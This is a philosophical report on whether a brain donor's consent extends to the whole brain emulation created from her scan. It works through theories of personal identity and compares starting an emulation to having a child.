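# Emulating one's own brain as an act of procreation: consent and the interests of the new being

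## What is being created, and why consent is in question

Whole brain emulation, popularly called mind uploading, is a proposed technology for running a particular person's mind on a computer. Engineers would scan one brain in fine detail and build software that reproduces its causal workings closely enough to reproduce its mental functions. The person whose brain is scanned is the donor, and the resulting running mind is the emulation. Nobody has done this with a human brain or is close to doing it.

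People usually ask whether the donor survives uploading. If the donor does not survive, or remains alive alongside the emulation, the emulation may be a different person who begins to exist when the software first runs. Agreeing to be emulated would then be somewhat like deciding to have a child, and a donor who signs a consent form would be signing for two people, one of whom does not exist yet.

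### Scan, model, run

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a technical roadmap from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gives the description of emulation that later surveys still use. The process has three steps, beginning with a scan that has to record the shape of every nerve cell and every connection between cells, along with much of the chemistry that governs how strongly one cell drives another. A neuron's thinnest branches are 50 nanometres across or less. Experts at a workshop Sandberg and Bostrom held in 2007 broadly agreed that the scan would need a resolution of 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres.

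In the second step, image-processing software turns the pictures into a model. It follows each cell from one picture to the next, locates the synapses (the junctions where cells signal to each other), sorts the cells into types and estimates the numbers that a simulation needs, such as the strength of each synapse. In the third step, a computer runs the model, updating the state of every part from moment to moment. The engineers also connect the model to a simulated body, and perhaps a simulated environment, so that the brain has something to sense and move.

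Sandberg and Bostrom hypothesize that emulating a brain would require only a full inventory of its parts and the local rules by which they affect each other, not a theory of how brains think. They allow that engineers could have all of this without understanding how it produces consciousness. So the people who start an emulation might be unable to tell from its design what sort of being, if any, they have created.

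An emulation differs from a program that merely imitates someone, and Sandberg and Bostrom give a formal version of the difference. Take a system whose state x changes at each step by a rule f, given inputs I, and whose output O depends on the state through a function g:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

A second system, with its own rule F, simulates the first if it starts from a matching state and gives the same outputs for the same inputs, within some tolerance. It emulates the first if F is also the same as the first system's rule f, up to a one-to-one relabelling of the states. This is too strict for brains, which are noisy and very plausibly chaotic, so two copies with minutely different starting points would soon diverge. Under a softer standard, an emulation must behave in a way the original might have behaved if it had met the same noise.

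*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the distinction with a language model trained on somebody's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, the model will most likely make up a plausible answer. An emulation would either retrieve the memory from the trace that the event left in the brain or report that there is none. The same goes for a memory of giving consent. A chatbot trained on the donor's letters can print "I agreed to this", but an emulation that says this does so because the donor's brain recorded the act of agreeing and the scan captured the record.

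### Scans that destroy the brain and scans that do not

A destructive scan takes the brain apart. Neuroscientists already map small brains this way. After the animal dies, they fix the tissue chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph them under an electron microscope, as Zanichelli and colleagues describe. Sandberg and Bostrom think destructive scanning is also the technically simplest way to scan a human brain. The scan could begin immediately after death or use frozen tissue.

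A non-destructive scan would leave the donor alive beside the emulation, but it faces physical obstacles. Living brains move. In cats, each pulse of blood shifts the tissue by 0.1 to 0.3 millimetres, thousands of times the width of the finest branches of neurons. X-rays strong enough to show the detail would injure the donor. Magnetic resonance imaging is less harmful, but the diffusion of water in living tissue limits its resolution to about 7.7 micrometres, which is far too coarse to show synapses. Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that a non-destructive scan would need at least very invasive instruments inside the skull's blood vessels, or else advanced nanomedicine. Seventeen years later, Zanichelli and colleagues still describe mapping at the level of synapses as inherently destructive.

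As of late 2026, the most complete work is on flies. In September, Google and the Janelia research campus published the wiring of one male fruit fly's entire central nervous system, which Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* calls the largest brain map to date. Andregg's *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (2026) had already claimed in March that the company Eon Systems had uploaded a fly. Two days later, the company's own technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), listed learning, plasticity and internal states such as hunger as largely missing from the model. In September, the neuroscientist Mineault wrote in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) that nobody has uploaded a fly and that virtual fly brains are not conscious. When Zanichelli and colleagues surveyed the field in 2025, the largest volume of human brain mapped at the level of synapses was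 about one cubic millimetre, and researchers had fully checked 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells.

### The assumption that somebody is there

Building a working model of a fly brain would not be the same as emulating one particular fly. In *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*, the Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes research on emulation, proposes checking whether a supposed upload carries the specific memories or synaptic weights of an individual. If it does not, the foundation calls it a generic model.

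Besides an emulation that keeps most of one brain's memories and skills, Sandberg and Bostrom's success criteria include an emulation that is conscious in the way a normal human being is, and one that is a continuation of the original person. They leave consciousness and identity unexamined as too hard to pin down in a technical roadmap, but questions of consent begin with these two issues. The rest of this report assumes that the emulation has the donor's memories and is conscious. It leaves open whether the emulation is also a continuation of the donor, since theories of personal identity disagree.

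The main doubt about the assumption is whether running the right software is enough for experience. Anyone who thinks it is has to accept multiple realizability, the view that different physical materials can support the same mental state. The philosopher John Searle denied that running a program is enough to produce a mind. A computer model of a brain might not produce consciousness, just as a computer model of a storm doesn't make anything wet. As Sandberg and Bostrom note, Searle also argued that replacing a brain bit by bit with artificial parts would gradually remove conscious experience.

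David Chalmers used the same sort of replacement to argue the opposite. If surgeons swapped a person's neurons for chips one at a time, and the chips did the same work, the person would go on saying that red looks as vivid as ever. If their experience were in fact fading, a perfectly rational person would be drastically wrong about their own mind, which Chalmers finds implausible. Behaviour cannot decide between the two views, because both are compatible with an emulation that does everything the donor would do.

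A discussion of consent should still assume that an emulation would be someone, because the difficulty arises only if that is true. If it is false, starting the emulation wrongs nobody, and only the donor's permission is needed. Sandberg similarly told a reporter for Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* that anyone who thinks emulation may be possible one day should also find it plausible that an emulation could have a mind and moral rights.

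### Mara's case

Suppose Mara signs a consent form on Monday. Technicians scan her brain without injuring her. A month later, they start an emulation that remembers signing the form, while Mara is still alive.

The memory of signing is hard to capture in a scan. Some of what a brain holds, such as working memory, may exist only as ongoing electrical activity, which a scan of structure would miss. Sandberg and Bostrom think the emulation would likely have amnesia for the time just before the scan, but Mara's memory of signing has had time to settle into her brain's wiring. Because the emulation starts a month after the scan, it knows nothing about the last four weeks of Mara's life, and from its first moment it has experiences that she does not share.

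With current technology, a scan that leaves Mara unharmed is much less likely than one that destroys her brain. The harmless scan is the more useful case to consider, though, because Mara is still alive afterward. She can say what she thinks of the emulation on the day it starts, and anyone who describes it as simply what became of Mara has to explain who the living woman is.

In a variant of the case, Mara is dying. She signs on Monday, the scan destroys her brain, and a month later the emulation starts. The emulation is then the only being that remembers signing. Mara's reasons for signing will probably differ too. The healthy Mara knew she would go home afterwards, whereas the dying Mara may sign in the hope of waking up.

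### What consent ordinarily does

Consent permits an act that would otherwise wrong the person who consents. A surgeon who cuts open a patient without permission commits an assault, because the patient has a claim against being cut. The same cut is treatment if the patient consents, because consenting waives that claim for that surgeon and that operation.

Consent has limits. It covers only what the person agreed to, so a patient who consents to losing an appendix has not consented to losing a kidney. A patient can usually withdraw consent until the procedure has gone too far to stop. Consent also does not make an operation wise. It answers the complaint that the surgeon acted without permission, but the patient may still have other complaints, such as that the surgeon was careless. Most important here, people can waive only their own claims, unless someone has given them authority over another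 person's. A surgeon who needs tissue from two competent adults must get consent from both, even if one knows the other well and is sure he would agree.

A signature counts as consent only if the signer was competent, informed and free. Competence is the ability to understand a decision and weigh it against one's own aims. Mara is competent when healthy, but when she is dying, her competence may depend on her illness and medication.

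Information is harder to supply. The clinic can tell Mara how the scanner works, how it could harm her body, who will keep the file, and who may run it. But it cannot give the first donors any testimony about what being an emulation is like. Sandberg told Gizmodo that emulations might have rights and still have "existences not worth experiencing", or be unable to express their wishes. A donor needs to have heard of these possibilities to know what she is agreeing to.

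Freedom, finally, means that nobody has coerced or manipulated Mara. Illness alone does not remove it, since a patient with only one treatment left can still validly consent to it. But a company would be manipulating Mara if it sold her the destructive scan as certain survival while she was dying. Philosophers dispute that claim, and she would hear it when she was least able to walk away.

### Whose permission the signature records

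Suppose Mara was competent, well informed and free when she consented. The clinic may then put her in the scanner, expose her to its risks and keep an intimate record of her brain. Without her consent, each of these would have wronged her.

Starting the emulation is a separate act, a month later, and it most affects the being it starts. That being becomes aware inside a computer, with memories of a body and a home. Other people decide whether it runs, how fast and in what surroundings. If its life is miserable, the emulation suffers rather than Mara, who may never hear of it. She can permit all this by signing only if she had the right to waive the emulation's claims, and it is unclear that she did.

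If asked whether it consented, the emulation will sincerely answer yes, because it remembers doing so. That answer may be correct on the same-person view, which holds that the emulation is the donor or a continuation of the donor. On the new-person view, the emulation is a different person who remembers the donor's consent as its own. Nobody could have asked this person beforehand, because they did not exist until the software ran.

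Withdrawing consent raises the same uncertainty more awkwardly. If Mara cancels during the month, the clinic should plainly not start the emulation. If she calls the day after the start to say she has changed her mind, and the permission was hers alone, the clinic should apparently switch the emulation off. But if the emulation objects, it is hard to believe that her call settles anything. If the emulation itself asks to stop, showing it Mara's form would be a poor answer unless the signature was in some sense the emulation's own.

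The signature alone does not settle whether starting the emulation wrongs it. It might not, since the emulation may be glad to exist, and parents also conceive children without the children's permission.

Lawmakers may one day have to decide whether a donor's consent should exempt self-emulation from restrictions on creating sentient software. Some philosophers want such restrictions. In 2021, Thomas Metzinger argued for a worldwide moratorium until 2050 on research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks producing it, because he feared it would create suffering on a vast scale. An exemption for consenting donors looks natural because self-emulation resembles an adult's private decision about her own mind, but if Mara can consent only for herself, the exemption would let her waive a protection meant for someone else.

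## Whether the emulation is the donor or someone new

Whether Mara's signature is also the emulation's depends on what makes someone the same person over time. By "same", philosophers mean one thing rather than two. Two copies of a newspaper can match exactly and still be two newspapers. The emulation's mind closely resembles Mara's mind on Monday, but that doesn't settle whether she and the emulation are one person.

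### If a person is a material thing

Perhaps Mara is simply an animal. In *The Central Dogma of Transhumanism*, the philosopher Eric Olson argues that people are made entirely of matter and are most probably organisms, since an organism is what they see in the mirror. A material thing can replace its parts gradually, as bodies do through metabolism, but it cannot lose them all at once and still exist. A brain scan transfers only information to the computer, so it cannot move an organism there, just as a telegraph cannot send a shoe or a dog. The organism stays behind, whether the scan leaves it unharmed or takes it apart.

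On this view, the emulation is a new person in both versions of the case, and only Mara consented. In the first version, Mara is healthy and goes home. In the second, she is dying, and a month after her death a different person wakes up with her memories.

Weber, in *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading*, defends a view more favorable to uploading, but it too implies that an emulation built from a scan is not the donor. The view rests on immanent causation, in which a thing's earlier states bring about its later ones. If sculptors gathered the dust of a crumbled Michelangelo statue and put every grain back in place, they would have made a replica, because the old statue did too little to bring the new one about. The same is true of software built from a scan. But if surgeons gradually replaced Mara's neurons with artificial ones, each state of her brain would largely produce the next,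 and she might survive.

Wiley and Koene (2016), in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading over Scan-and-Copy*, deny that the method of uploading affects whether the donor survives. They imagine artificial neurons that learn to imitate the natural ones and then take over all at once. The resulting brain could be physically identical to one built from a scan, except for its location, and it seems odd that location should decide whether somebody survived. The takeover could also be slower, lasting nearly three years at a thousand neurons per second, but no speed between an instant and three years looks like the point at which survival begins.

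Weber replies that the speed of replacement matters because it affects how far a thing sustains itself. A tree whose cells all changed in an instant would be a new tree. That seems right about trees, but Wiley and Koene doubt that minds persist the way trees do. If Weber is right, a donor who chose slow replacement, rather than a scan as Mara did, would have consented for the resulting mind, because she would be that mind.

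### Psychological continuity and the rule against branching

Many defenders of uploading think that a later person is Mara if the two are psychologically continuous, which means that overlapping chains of memory, intention and character link them and that the later mental states depend causally on the earlier ones. The emulation passes this test; its memory of signing, for example, was caused by Mara's signing.

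But the woman at home passes this test too. If Monday's Mara is the same person as both that woman and the emulation, then the woman and the emulation are the same person. Yet there are two of them, and one can be asleep while the other is awake. The usual fix is to add a no-branching condition, under which continuity preserves a person only if there is a single continuer.

The repair works well enough for the dying Mara. She has one continuer, so she survives as the emulation, which therefore gave its own consent. For the healthy Mara, as Olson points out, the condition has an absurd result. She has two continuers, so neither is her. When the technicians start the software, Mara, who is at home making dinner, ceases to exist without feeling anything, and a new woman with her memories takes her place. Neither the new woman nor the emulation gave consent.

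Defenders can add a rule that when there are two continuers, the one with the original body is the original person. Mara then lives on and the emulation is someone new. Olson calls this addition unprincipled, because the same theory treats the body as irrelevant whenever there is only one continuer.

The theory looks even stranger when applied to consent. Two emulations could be made from identical scan data by identical steps, yet only one would have consented, because the other's donor was still alive. A clinic could secure an emulation's own consent by destroying the donor's brain, and lose it by running a second copy at the same time. Whether a patient consented to an operation does not ordinarily depend on what the hospital later does to somebody else.

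### Branches, types and copies

Some writers drop the rule against branching. Wiley (2023), in *Nondestructive Mind Uploading and the Stream of Consciousness*, compares non-destructive uploading to cell division, which leaves two daughter cells and no way to call one the original and the other the copy. On this view, which Wiley calls branching identity, the woman at home and the emulation are equally continuations of Monday's Mara.

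Wiley thinks the opposite intuition comes from telling the story so that "you" stay in your body and watch the copy wake up. But two people remember lying down in the scanner, and calling only one of them "you" assumes the conclusion. Saying that Mara's stream of experience stays in her body doesn't help either, because people fall asleep in one room and wake in another, or put on a virtual reality headset and seem to be elsewhere, without becoming anybody new. These examples show that a jump in apparent location cannot end a person, but showing that a second body can carry the same person requires a positive account of what people are.

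Wiley argues that a person is a type, a pattern that can have several instances, or tokens, as the word "the" has many tokens on a page. Just after copying, one type has two tokens. Once the tokens diverge, they belong to two types with a common ancestor. Mara's emulation starts from month-old data, so it differs from her immediately, but both descend from the woman who signed.

So the signature is part of both Mara's history and her emulation's, but neither has special authority over the other from then on. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues, 2025) attributes to Cerullo and Wiley the view that each branch immediately becomes a distinct person, so terminating one would be a death. It contrasts this with the neuroscientist Kenneth Hayworth's view that identity consists mainly in memories, so deleting a branch might be permissible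 if the memories persist elsewhere. A day after it starts, Mara's emulation has one day of memories that she lacks, so on Hayworth's view switching it off would destroy very little.

Goldwater (2021), in *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, argues that uploading can preserve people only if minds are abstract objects with many possible instances, as novels are. Goldwater compares uploading to faxing, which sends instructions for marking another sheet rather than the paper itself. A novel survives as long as any copy does, but a painting does not survive in a photograph. Goldwater takes no stand on whether people are like novels, and notes that the leading theories of identity, including the psychological one, treat them more like paintings.

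Even if Mara is a type with many instances, as a novel is, it takes an argument to credit her consent to all of them. One body signed the form on one Monday, and what happens to one instance need not apply to the type, just as coffee spilled on one copy does not stain the novel. Walker (2020), in *Branching Is Not a Bug; It’s a Feature*, suggests an argument from criminal law, claiming that theories which rule out splitting go badly wrong about punishment. If splitting ended a person, a murderer could escape guilt by duplicating himself, since neither of the resulting people would have killed anybody. If both resulting people do inherit the crime, perhaps consent given before a split passes to both in the same way.

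The parallel between guilt and consent is imperfect. Courts would have a good reason to hold an emulation guilty of its donor's crimes, because otherwise offenders could profit from duplication. Holding the emulation to its donor's consent would remove a protection from it, often to the advantage of whoever is running it. Walker also concedes, in the abstract of *Personal Identity and Uploading*, that uploading saves the type but not the token, so the particular being that signed would not be the one in the computer.

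Olson's more basic objection is that patterns do not do anything or change. When people move chairs from a square into a circle, the chairs take on a new pattern, but the square itself does not become circular. People do wake up, think and change their minds, so a person can at most be an instance of a pattern, and the instance in the computer is not the one in Mara's skull.

He also imagines two societies with a scan of the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's brain. The British society wants to question him about his work but fears the interrogation would be traumatic, so it plans to make a mere replica. The Austrian society wants the man himself. If uploading preserves people, both would have to do the same thing with the data. The British plan also has an ethical flaw, because someone with Wittgenstein's mind would undergo the interrogation either way.

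### Two signers with one hand

The philosopher David Lewis allowed for splitting by counting two people even before the split. On his view, a person extends through time and consists of brief segments called person-stages. Psychological continuity links the stages into a chain, and a person is any such chain that isn't part of a longer one. When a mind splits, there are two of these chains, which share their earlier stages.

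On Lewis's view, surprisingly, the emulation took part in the signing. The emulation is the whole person whose later stages run on a computer, and its earlier stages include Mara's childhood and the moment on Monday when she picked up the pen. It is as old as the woman who now lives at home, but it is a different person because their chains of stages separate. Lewis's view therefore fits neither of the usual positions, that the emulation is the donor or that it is someone new who began to exist when the software first ran.

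Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Survival and Identity"*, considers what two people who share one brain before a split can want when they wish to survive. A similar question arises about what they can agree to. Derek Parfit had objected that if one of them dies soon after the split, the other's long life doesn't give the dead one what he wanted. Lewis answered that he could not have wanted his own survival in particular, because the stage they share before the split thinks for both, and neither can have a thought that the other lacks. They can share a weak wish that at least one of them survive, or a strong wish that both do.

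Lewis did not discuss consent, but the same limit seems to apply. At the signing stage, Mara could not accept life in a computer on behalf of the emulation alone. She could only accept, for both the donor and the emulation, that one of them would wake up there. If she did not realize that there were two of them, she did not accept even that. She signed expecting to go home, which was false for one of the signers. Her consent then resembles that of a patient who was mistaken about which operation she was going to have, and a surgeon could hardly rely on it.

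It also matters when the donor and the emulation split. Lewis discusses a fictional insurance scheme in which a machine records clients' minds from time to time and, after a fatal accident, plays the latest recording into a blank brain. He places the split at the recording, not the playback. On that view, Mara and the emulation separated at the scan. If she signs an amendment during the following month, perhaps letting the company run the emulation faster, only she has signed it, not the emulation.

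On Lewis's multiple occupancy view, the number of people who signed on Monday also depends on later events. Only one person signed if the clinic loses Mara's file, but eleven did if it runs ten copies and she lives on. Nobody in the room could have known the number at the time. Walker rejects multiple occupancy, although he too wants to allow that a person can split.

Olson doubts that Lewis's stages would form a person in the case of uploading, because he thinks stages belong to one person only if the earlier has a selfish reason to care about the later. He imagines that kidnappers are about to scan him harmlessly and then torture either the man with his body or the emulation, and that they let him choose which. If uploading preserved what matters to him, he should be indifferent, but he would far rather they tortured the emulation. Mara would probably choose the same way, which suggests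 that she too regards it as somebody else. Olson admits that such reactions could be mistaken, and Wiley would say that they simply favour the original body again.

### When identity is not what matters

Parfit argued that if a person divides in two, neither of the resulting people is strictly the original, but each may have everything worth wanting in ordinary survival. In his view, what matters is psychological continuity and connectedness, which one person can have with two successors. It may not be worth trying to settle whether either successor is "really" the same person.

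Parfit's view gives Mara a reason to care about the emulation's future much as she cares about her own, but it does not follow that her act is the emulation's act. Olson notes that the relation that justifies selfish concern may also carry moral responsibility and the right to compensation. Someone who accepts that could say the same of consent. But a reason to care about someone does not normally bring the power to waive her claims, so Parfit's view needs a separate argument to connect the two.

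| View | Non-destructive scan: is the consent the emulation's own? | Destructive scan: is it the emulation's own? |
|---|---|---|
| Biological view of Olson | No. Mara lives on and the emulation is new. | No. Mara is dead and the emulation is new. |
| Immanent causation, as in Weber | No. | No, although gradual replacement might preserve her. |
| Psychological continuity without branching | No. On the strict version, the living woman did not consent either. | Yes, if only one emulation runs. |
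| Branching identity of Wiley | Yes, by descent, and equally the living woman's. | Yes. |
| A mind as a type | Yes for the type, no for the particular instance. | The same. |
| Overlapping persons of Lewis | Yes. Two people signed together. | Yes. One person signed and continues. |
| Parfit's view | Not strictly, though what matters in survival is present. | Perhaps an empty question, though what matters is present. |

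### Rothblatt's argument that the original's request is enough

Martine Rothblatt, a lawyer and entrepreneur, used the same-person view in 2011 to answer the problem of consent directly. Her essay, IEET's *Creating Ethical Beings Ethically*, appeared with the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, a think tank. She writes about "mindclones", which software would build from a "mindfile" of somebody's digital records, such as recordings and photographs. An emulation made from a brain scan should be closer to its original, so her argument ought to work at least as well for Mara. It runs roughly as follows:

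1. Creating a conscious being requires the consent of the person it affects.
2. People may consent to changes in their own bodies and minds, provided that no doctor has to harm them without a countervailing benefit.
3. A mindclone and its biological original are the same person.
4. Activating a mindclone therefore creates nobody. An existing person goes from one instantiation to two.
5. So the original's request is all the consent that anybody needs.

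Rothblatt compares mindcloning to plastic surgery. She argues that nobody objects if a person authorizes one or many operations that change her face almost beyond recognition, and she calls mindcloning "cyber surgery" outside the body. Any pain or fear it causes, she says, belongs to an existing soul that now spans a brain and a computer. She also offers an alternative that does not depend on the third premise, in which a guardian or ethics committee consents for the new being.

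The argument depends on that premise. In another essay that IEET published, Rothblatt offers a proof that a person and her mindclone have one identity, because identity comes from memories and patterns of thought, and the two have the same ones. (She cites the associative law, but the principle she states is transitivity.) The proof shows at most that both have the same kind of mind. They could still be separate individuals, just as two copies of a novel have the same words but one can be destroyed without the other.

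Rothblatt has a better argument, based on how people change over time. Her *What Are Mindclones?* describes a friend who spends ten years in Ethiopia and then ten in China, and comes back altered but recognizably the same man. She argues that if people stay themselves through so much change, a difference of location shouldn't matter. One reply is that Mara at twenty and Mara at forty never meet, so they cannot quarrel, and neither can suffer while the other feels fine. In *How can a mindclone be an exact copy of a person's mind?*, Rothblatt (2011) accepts that a mindclone and its original can only infer each other's inner states from conversation and behaviour, as she does with her spouse. She thinks the inference would be good enough to establish one identity, but two different people usually have to infer each other's feelings too.

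The comparison with surgery breaks down at the same point. A woman who regrets her new face chose it herself, and she can refuse the next operation. Mara will not feel the emulation's pain, and the emulation cannot refuse anything before it exists. The proviso about harm also becomes dangerous if Mara and the emulation are treated as one person. Surgeons may hurt a patient's arm to save her life because she both bears the pain and gets the benefit. By the same reasoning, the emulation's misery could be justified by work that makes Mara rich.

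### When Mara wants it switched off

Mara's case is a hard test for Rothblatt's argument. The day after her emulation is started, Mara calls the clinic and asks it to switch the emulation off, but the emulation objects. If the two are one person, the same patient is both asking for the shutdown and objecting to it.

Rothblatt (2012) argues in *The Legal Status of Multiple Revived Versions of a Person* that versions of a person can conflict without being different people, just as someone can be "of two minds" without becoming two people. Even if we accept the comparison, it does not help Mara, because a decent surgeon would wait if one patient said both "stop" and "go on" about something irreversible.

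*What If the Mindware Is Buggy* (2010), a post on Rothblatt's mindclone blog, gives more definite rules. The original may painlessly terminate a certified mindclone that has diverged from her, and this "would not be murder", because her identity lives on. Certification requires the original to swear that the two have shared one identity for at least a year, and may also require psychologists to confirm it. Before certification, the new being is its creator's parental responsibility, and killing it is a form of murder.

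Under these rules Mara cannot switch off a day-old emulation. But the clinic started it on the assumption that it and the donor shared an identity, which nobody could certify for another year. Rothblatt could reply that the certificate would only confirm what was true from the beginning. By the same reasoning, an emulation that failed the test would have been a separate being from the beginning, so the donor's request was never its consent.

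The certificate also gives a donor who wants to be rid of her emulation a strong reason to swear that it is her, because the oath brings the right to end it. The emulation could presumably have Mara painlessly killed on the same grounds, which few people who accept the argument from plastic surgery will accept.

By 2012 Rothblatt had also proposed that an unhappy version could ask a court for a "no fault" separation, modeled on divorce, if psychologists certified that it had become different enough to count as a new person. This would protect the emulation, and it is consistent with the original consent having been valid when the software started. It fits poorly with *What Are Mindclones?*, where Rothblatt holds that the two remain one person even after going separate ways for years. According to Kirkus Reviews, her later book *Virtually Human* still maintains that a properly made mindclone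 "is not a separate identity". The Escapist reports that the same book calls for the penalties for deleting a mindclone to match those for abusing a mind in a human brain. The position on penalties is easier to defend than the one on identity, and it gives the emulation a claim that Mara cannot waive by calling the clinic.

### What practitioners expect

Practitioners of biostasis, the long-term preservation of people in the hope of later recovery, have a practical interest in this dispute. McKenzie and colleagues invited 46 of them to take a survey that ran from April to June 2025, and 22 replied. In one question, the researchers asked what respondents thought of whole brain emulation "as a revival option for yourself", assuming that it worked optimally. They asked those who did not want biostasis to answer as somebody they knew who had signed up.

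Thirteen respondents (59%) mostly or fully expected emulation to be revival and allow continuity of experience, and three (14%) leaned that way. One (5%) was unsure, one (5%) leaned against, and four (18%) mostly or fully expected it not to be revival.

The sample is tiny, and it is far from neutral because the researchers recruited through their own networks and the speakers' list of a biostasis conference. They acknowledge that practitioners are likely to be optimistic. Because the survey was about reviving preserved people, the answers apply more to the dying Mara than to the healthy one. McKenzie and colleagues cite another survey in which about half of cryonicists thought an emulation would be them in the ways that matter. In a survey of philosophers about teletransportation, which destroys a body and rebuilds it elsewhere from information, 40.1% called the result death and 35.2% called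 it survival.

One practitioner remarked that a faithful emulation of an enthusiast would still be enthusiastic. If so, asking the emulation whether it is the donor could not settle the question, because an emulation of a donor who believed people survive uploading would say it had survived whether or not it had.

### Remembering consent and having given it

The same goes for the emulation's memory of the form. Gäb (2023) observes in *Should You Upload Your Mind?* that his upload would say it was him, vividly remember his past and feel like him, and might still not be him. Mara's emulation may describe the pen exactly and repeat her reasons, but that is evidence only that somebody signed, which nobody disputes.

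In ordinary life, too, remembering an act of consent is neither necessary nor sufficient for having consented. A patient who agrees to an operation and then forgets the conversation because of a sedative has still given the surgeon permission. If a hypnotist gave another patient a false memory of agreeing, the surgeon would not have her permission, however clearly she recalled giving it.

Suppose the dying Mara signs an extra page minutes before the scan, too late for the memory to be stored in her brain's wiring. On the same-person view, the emulation consented to that page but won't remember signing it. On the new-person view, it never consented to anything, even though it remembers Monday's form perfectly.

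Gäb thinks nobody knows which facts would make an upload's experiences his own, but he still advises a dying person to accept the offer because that person has nothing to lose. That may be good advice for Mara, who is dying. But if the new-person view is right, she is also taking a risk on behalf of whoever wakes up, and that person could lose a great deal.

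## How far making an emulation resembles having a child

If the new-person view is right, Mara's emulation is somebody who did not exist until the software ran, and starting it resembles procreation. Procreation ordinarily means conceiving and bearing children, so it must be defined more broadly to include emulations, as deliberately causing a new subject with interests of its own to exist.

A subject is a being that has experiences, and it has interests of its own if its life can go well or badly for it. It is new if it is an additional individual, however closely it resembles someone else. "Deliberately" excludes accidental pregnancies, because the question is what people may decide to do. It still covers the dying Mara, because she intends somebody to wake up in the computer, even though she mistakenly hopes it will be her.

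In her essay on consent, published by IEET, Rothblatt draws a similar line between mindclones and "bemans", conscious software beings who are not copies of anybody. She writes that making a beman could be an exercise of personal autonomy only in the sense that people have a right to create new life, as in biological reproduction. She exempts mindclones because she regards them as extensions of their originals. Anyone who rejects that claim has to group Mara's emulation with the bemans.

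The definition leaves open who the emulation's parents are, if it has any. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Parenthood and Procreation* separates legal, moral, social and biological parenthood, and describes rival theories of how someone becomes a moral parent. If parenthood depends on genes, the emulation has no parents, since software has no genes. If it depends on intentions, Mara is a candidate because she asked for the emulation to be made. Strauss (2025), in *Parents by Procreation*, argues that someone who helps create an infant has a special duty to ensure it receives care, but that this duty is too weak to make anyone a parent. On this view, Mara could owe the emulation a great deal without being its mother.

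### Tools, patients and longer lives

A tool has no interests, so its makers may use it as they like if they harm nobody else, but their motive does not determine whether they have made a tool. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) imagines a company, OpenMind, that creates an artificial mind, Emma, for instrumental reasons. Unlike parents who plan to love their child, the company does not plan to promote Emma's happiness for her own sake. It can also foresee that aligning her aims with its own will harm her, and that most of this harm will not benefit her. But Emma can suffer, so she is somebody rather than a tool, and the company has procreated for bad reasons. The same would be true of a clinic that started Mara's emulation to do its bookkeeping.

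Wanting something from the new being is not always so bad. Brock's *Cloning Human Beings*, a 1997 paper for the US National Bioethics Advisory Commission, discusses the Ayala family in California. They conceived a child hoping it could be a bone marrow donor for their teenage daughter, who had leukemia, and said they would love the child whether or not it could donate. Brock thinks this was acceptable because they did not value the child solely as a means.

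Medical treatment, by contrast, helps someone who already exists. Rothblatt compares waking a mindclone to bringing a patient out of a medically induced coma. But that patient already had a life and would lose the rest of it if the doctors never woke her, whereas no one is left unconscious if the technicians never start Mara's emulation.

On the new-person view, the emulation also does not extend Mara's life, even if she is dying. It may continue her projects, for example by finishing a book she began, but a daughter could do that too.

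### What the emulation shares with a newborn

*Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) names three features that creating a conscious artificial being would share with having a child. The makers bring it into existence without its consent, they shape the basic workings of its mind, and they are responsible for the conditions it lives in. All three apply to Mara's emulation, which, like a child, cannot refuse or ask for better terms.

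A child and an emulation also both depend on whoever made them. An infant dies without care, and an emulation stops without a computer and electricity. But the infant's dependence shrinks every year, while an emulation may depend on the owner of the hardware for as long as it runs.

*The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood* (2023) argues that if people made genuinely humanlike AI, they would owe it more than they owe human strangers, because they would be responsible for its existence and, to a large extent, for its happiness or misery. Some people think that a created being has weaker claims against its makers because it owes them its existence, a view the paper calls "exactly backwards". The paper's argument seems right about parents, who cannot excuse neglect by saying that the child would not otherwise have been born. An emulation is about as humanlike as software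 could be, so the argument should apply to it if it applies to any artificial mind.

### Where the comparison strains

The emulation starts life as an adult, with settled values and opinions. Parents have years to form a child's values, and they may give the child orders in the meantime. *Special Agents*, a paper on parental authority, observes that the same relationship between adults would count as paternalistic oppression. Since Mara's emulation already has an adult's judgment, whoever makes it takes on a parent's duties but has no right to give it orders. The comparison with having a child is weaker only in that respect.

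Unlike a newborn, the emulation begins with attachments. It remembers a husband and a house that are Mara's, and if Mara has a daughter, it remembers giving birth to her. In *Human Cloning and Human Dignity* (2002), the President's Council on Bioethics, which advised the US president, worried about similar confusion about family roles in families with clones, where a woman could give birth to her own genetic twin. A clone, however, would begin with no family to miss. The emulation's attachments weaken the comparison with ordinary birth and give its maker more responsibility.

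Unlike a child, who can complain that it never asked to be born, the emulation will remember agreeing to be created. But it did not itself give the consent it remembers, so the memory changes its feelings more than its maker's obligations. It may blame itself for a decision that Mara made. The memory does not weaken the moral comparison with a child, though it makes the emulation less likely to draw that comparison.

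The emulation's lack of a childhood weakens the comparison more, because raising a child is much of the reason for having one. *Creating Human Beings*, a chapter in a bioethics textbook, holds that procreation is valuable largely because it lets people be parents. It dismisses the desire to make a child who resembles oneself as "too trivial, if not narcissistic". Mara will not raise the emulation, and apart from any work it does for her, she mostly gets a being who resembles her.

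The same chapter derives a right to procreate from people's right to control their own bodies. Others may not stop consenting adults from having sex or interfere with a woman who wants to continue her pregnancy, and patients may agree to fertility treatment as they may to other medical procedures. This argument covers Mara's scan but not the technicians' starting a program a month later, which involves nobody's body. Any right Mara has to have them start it needs another basis.

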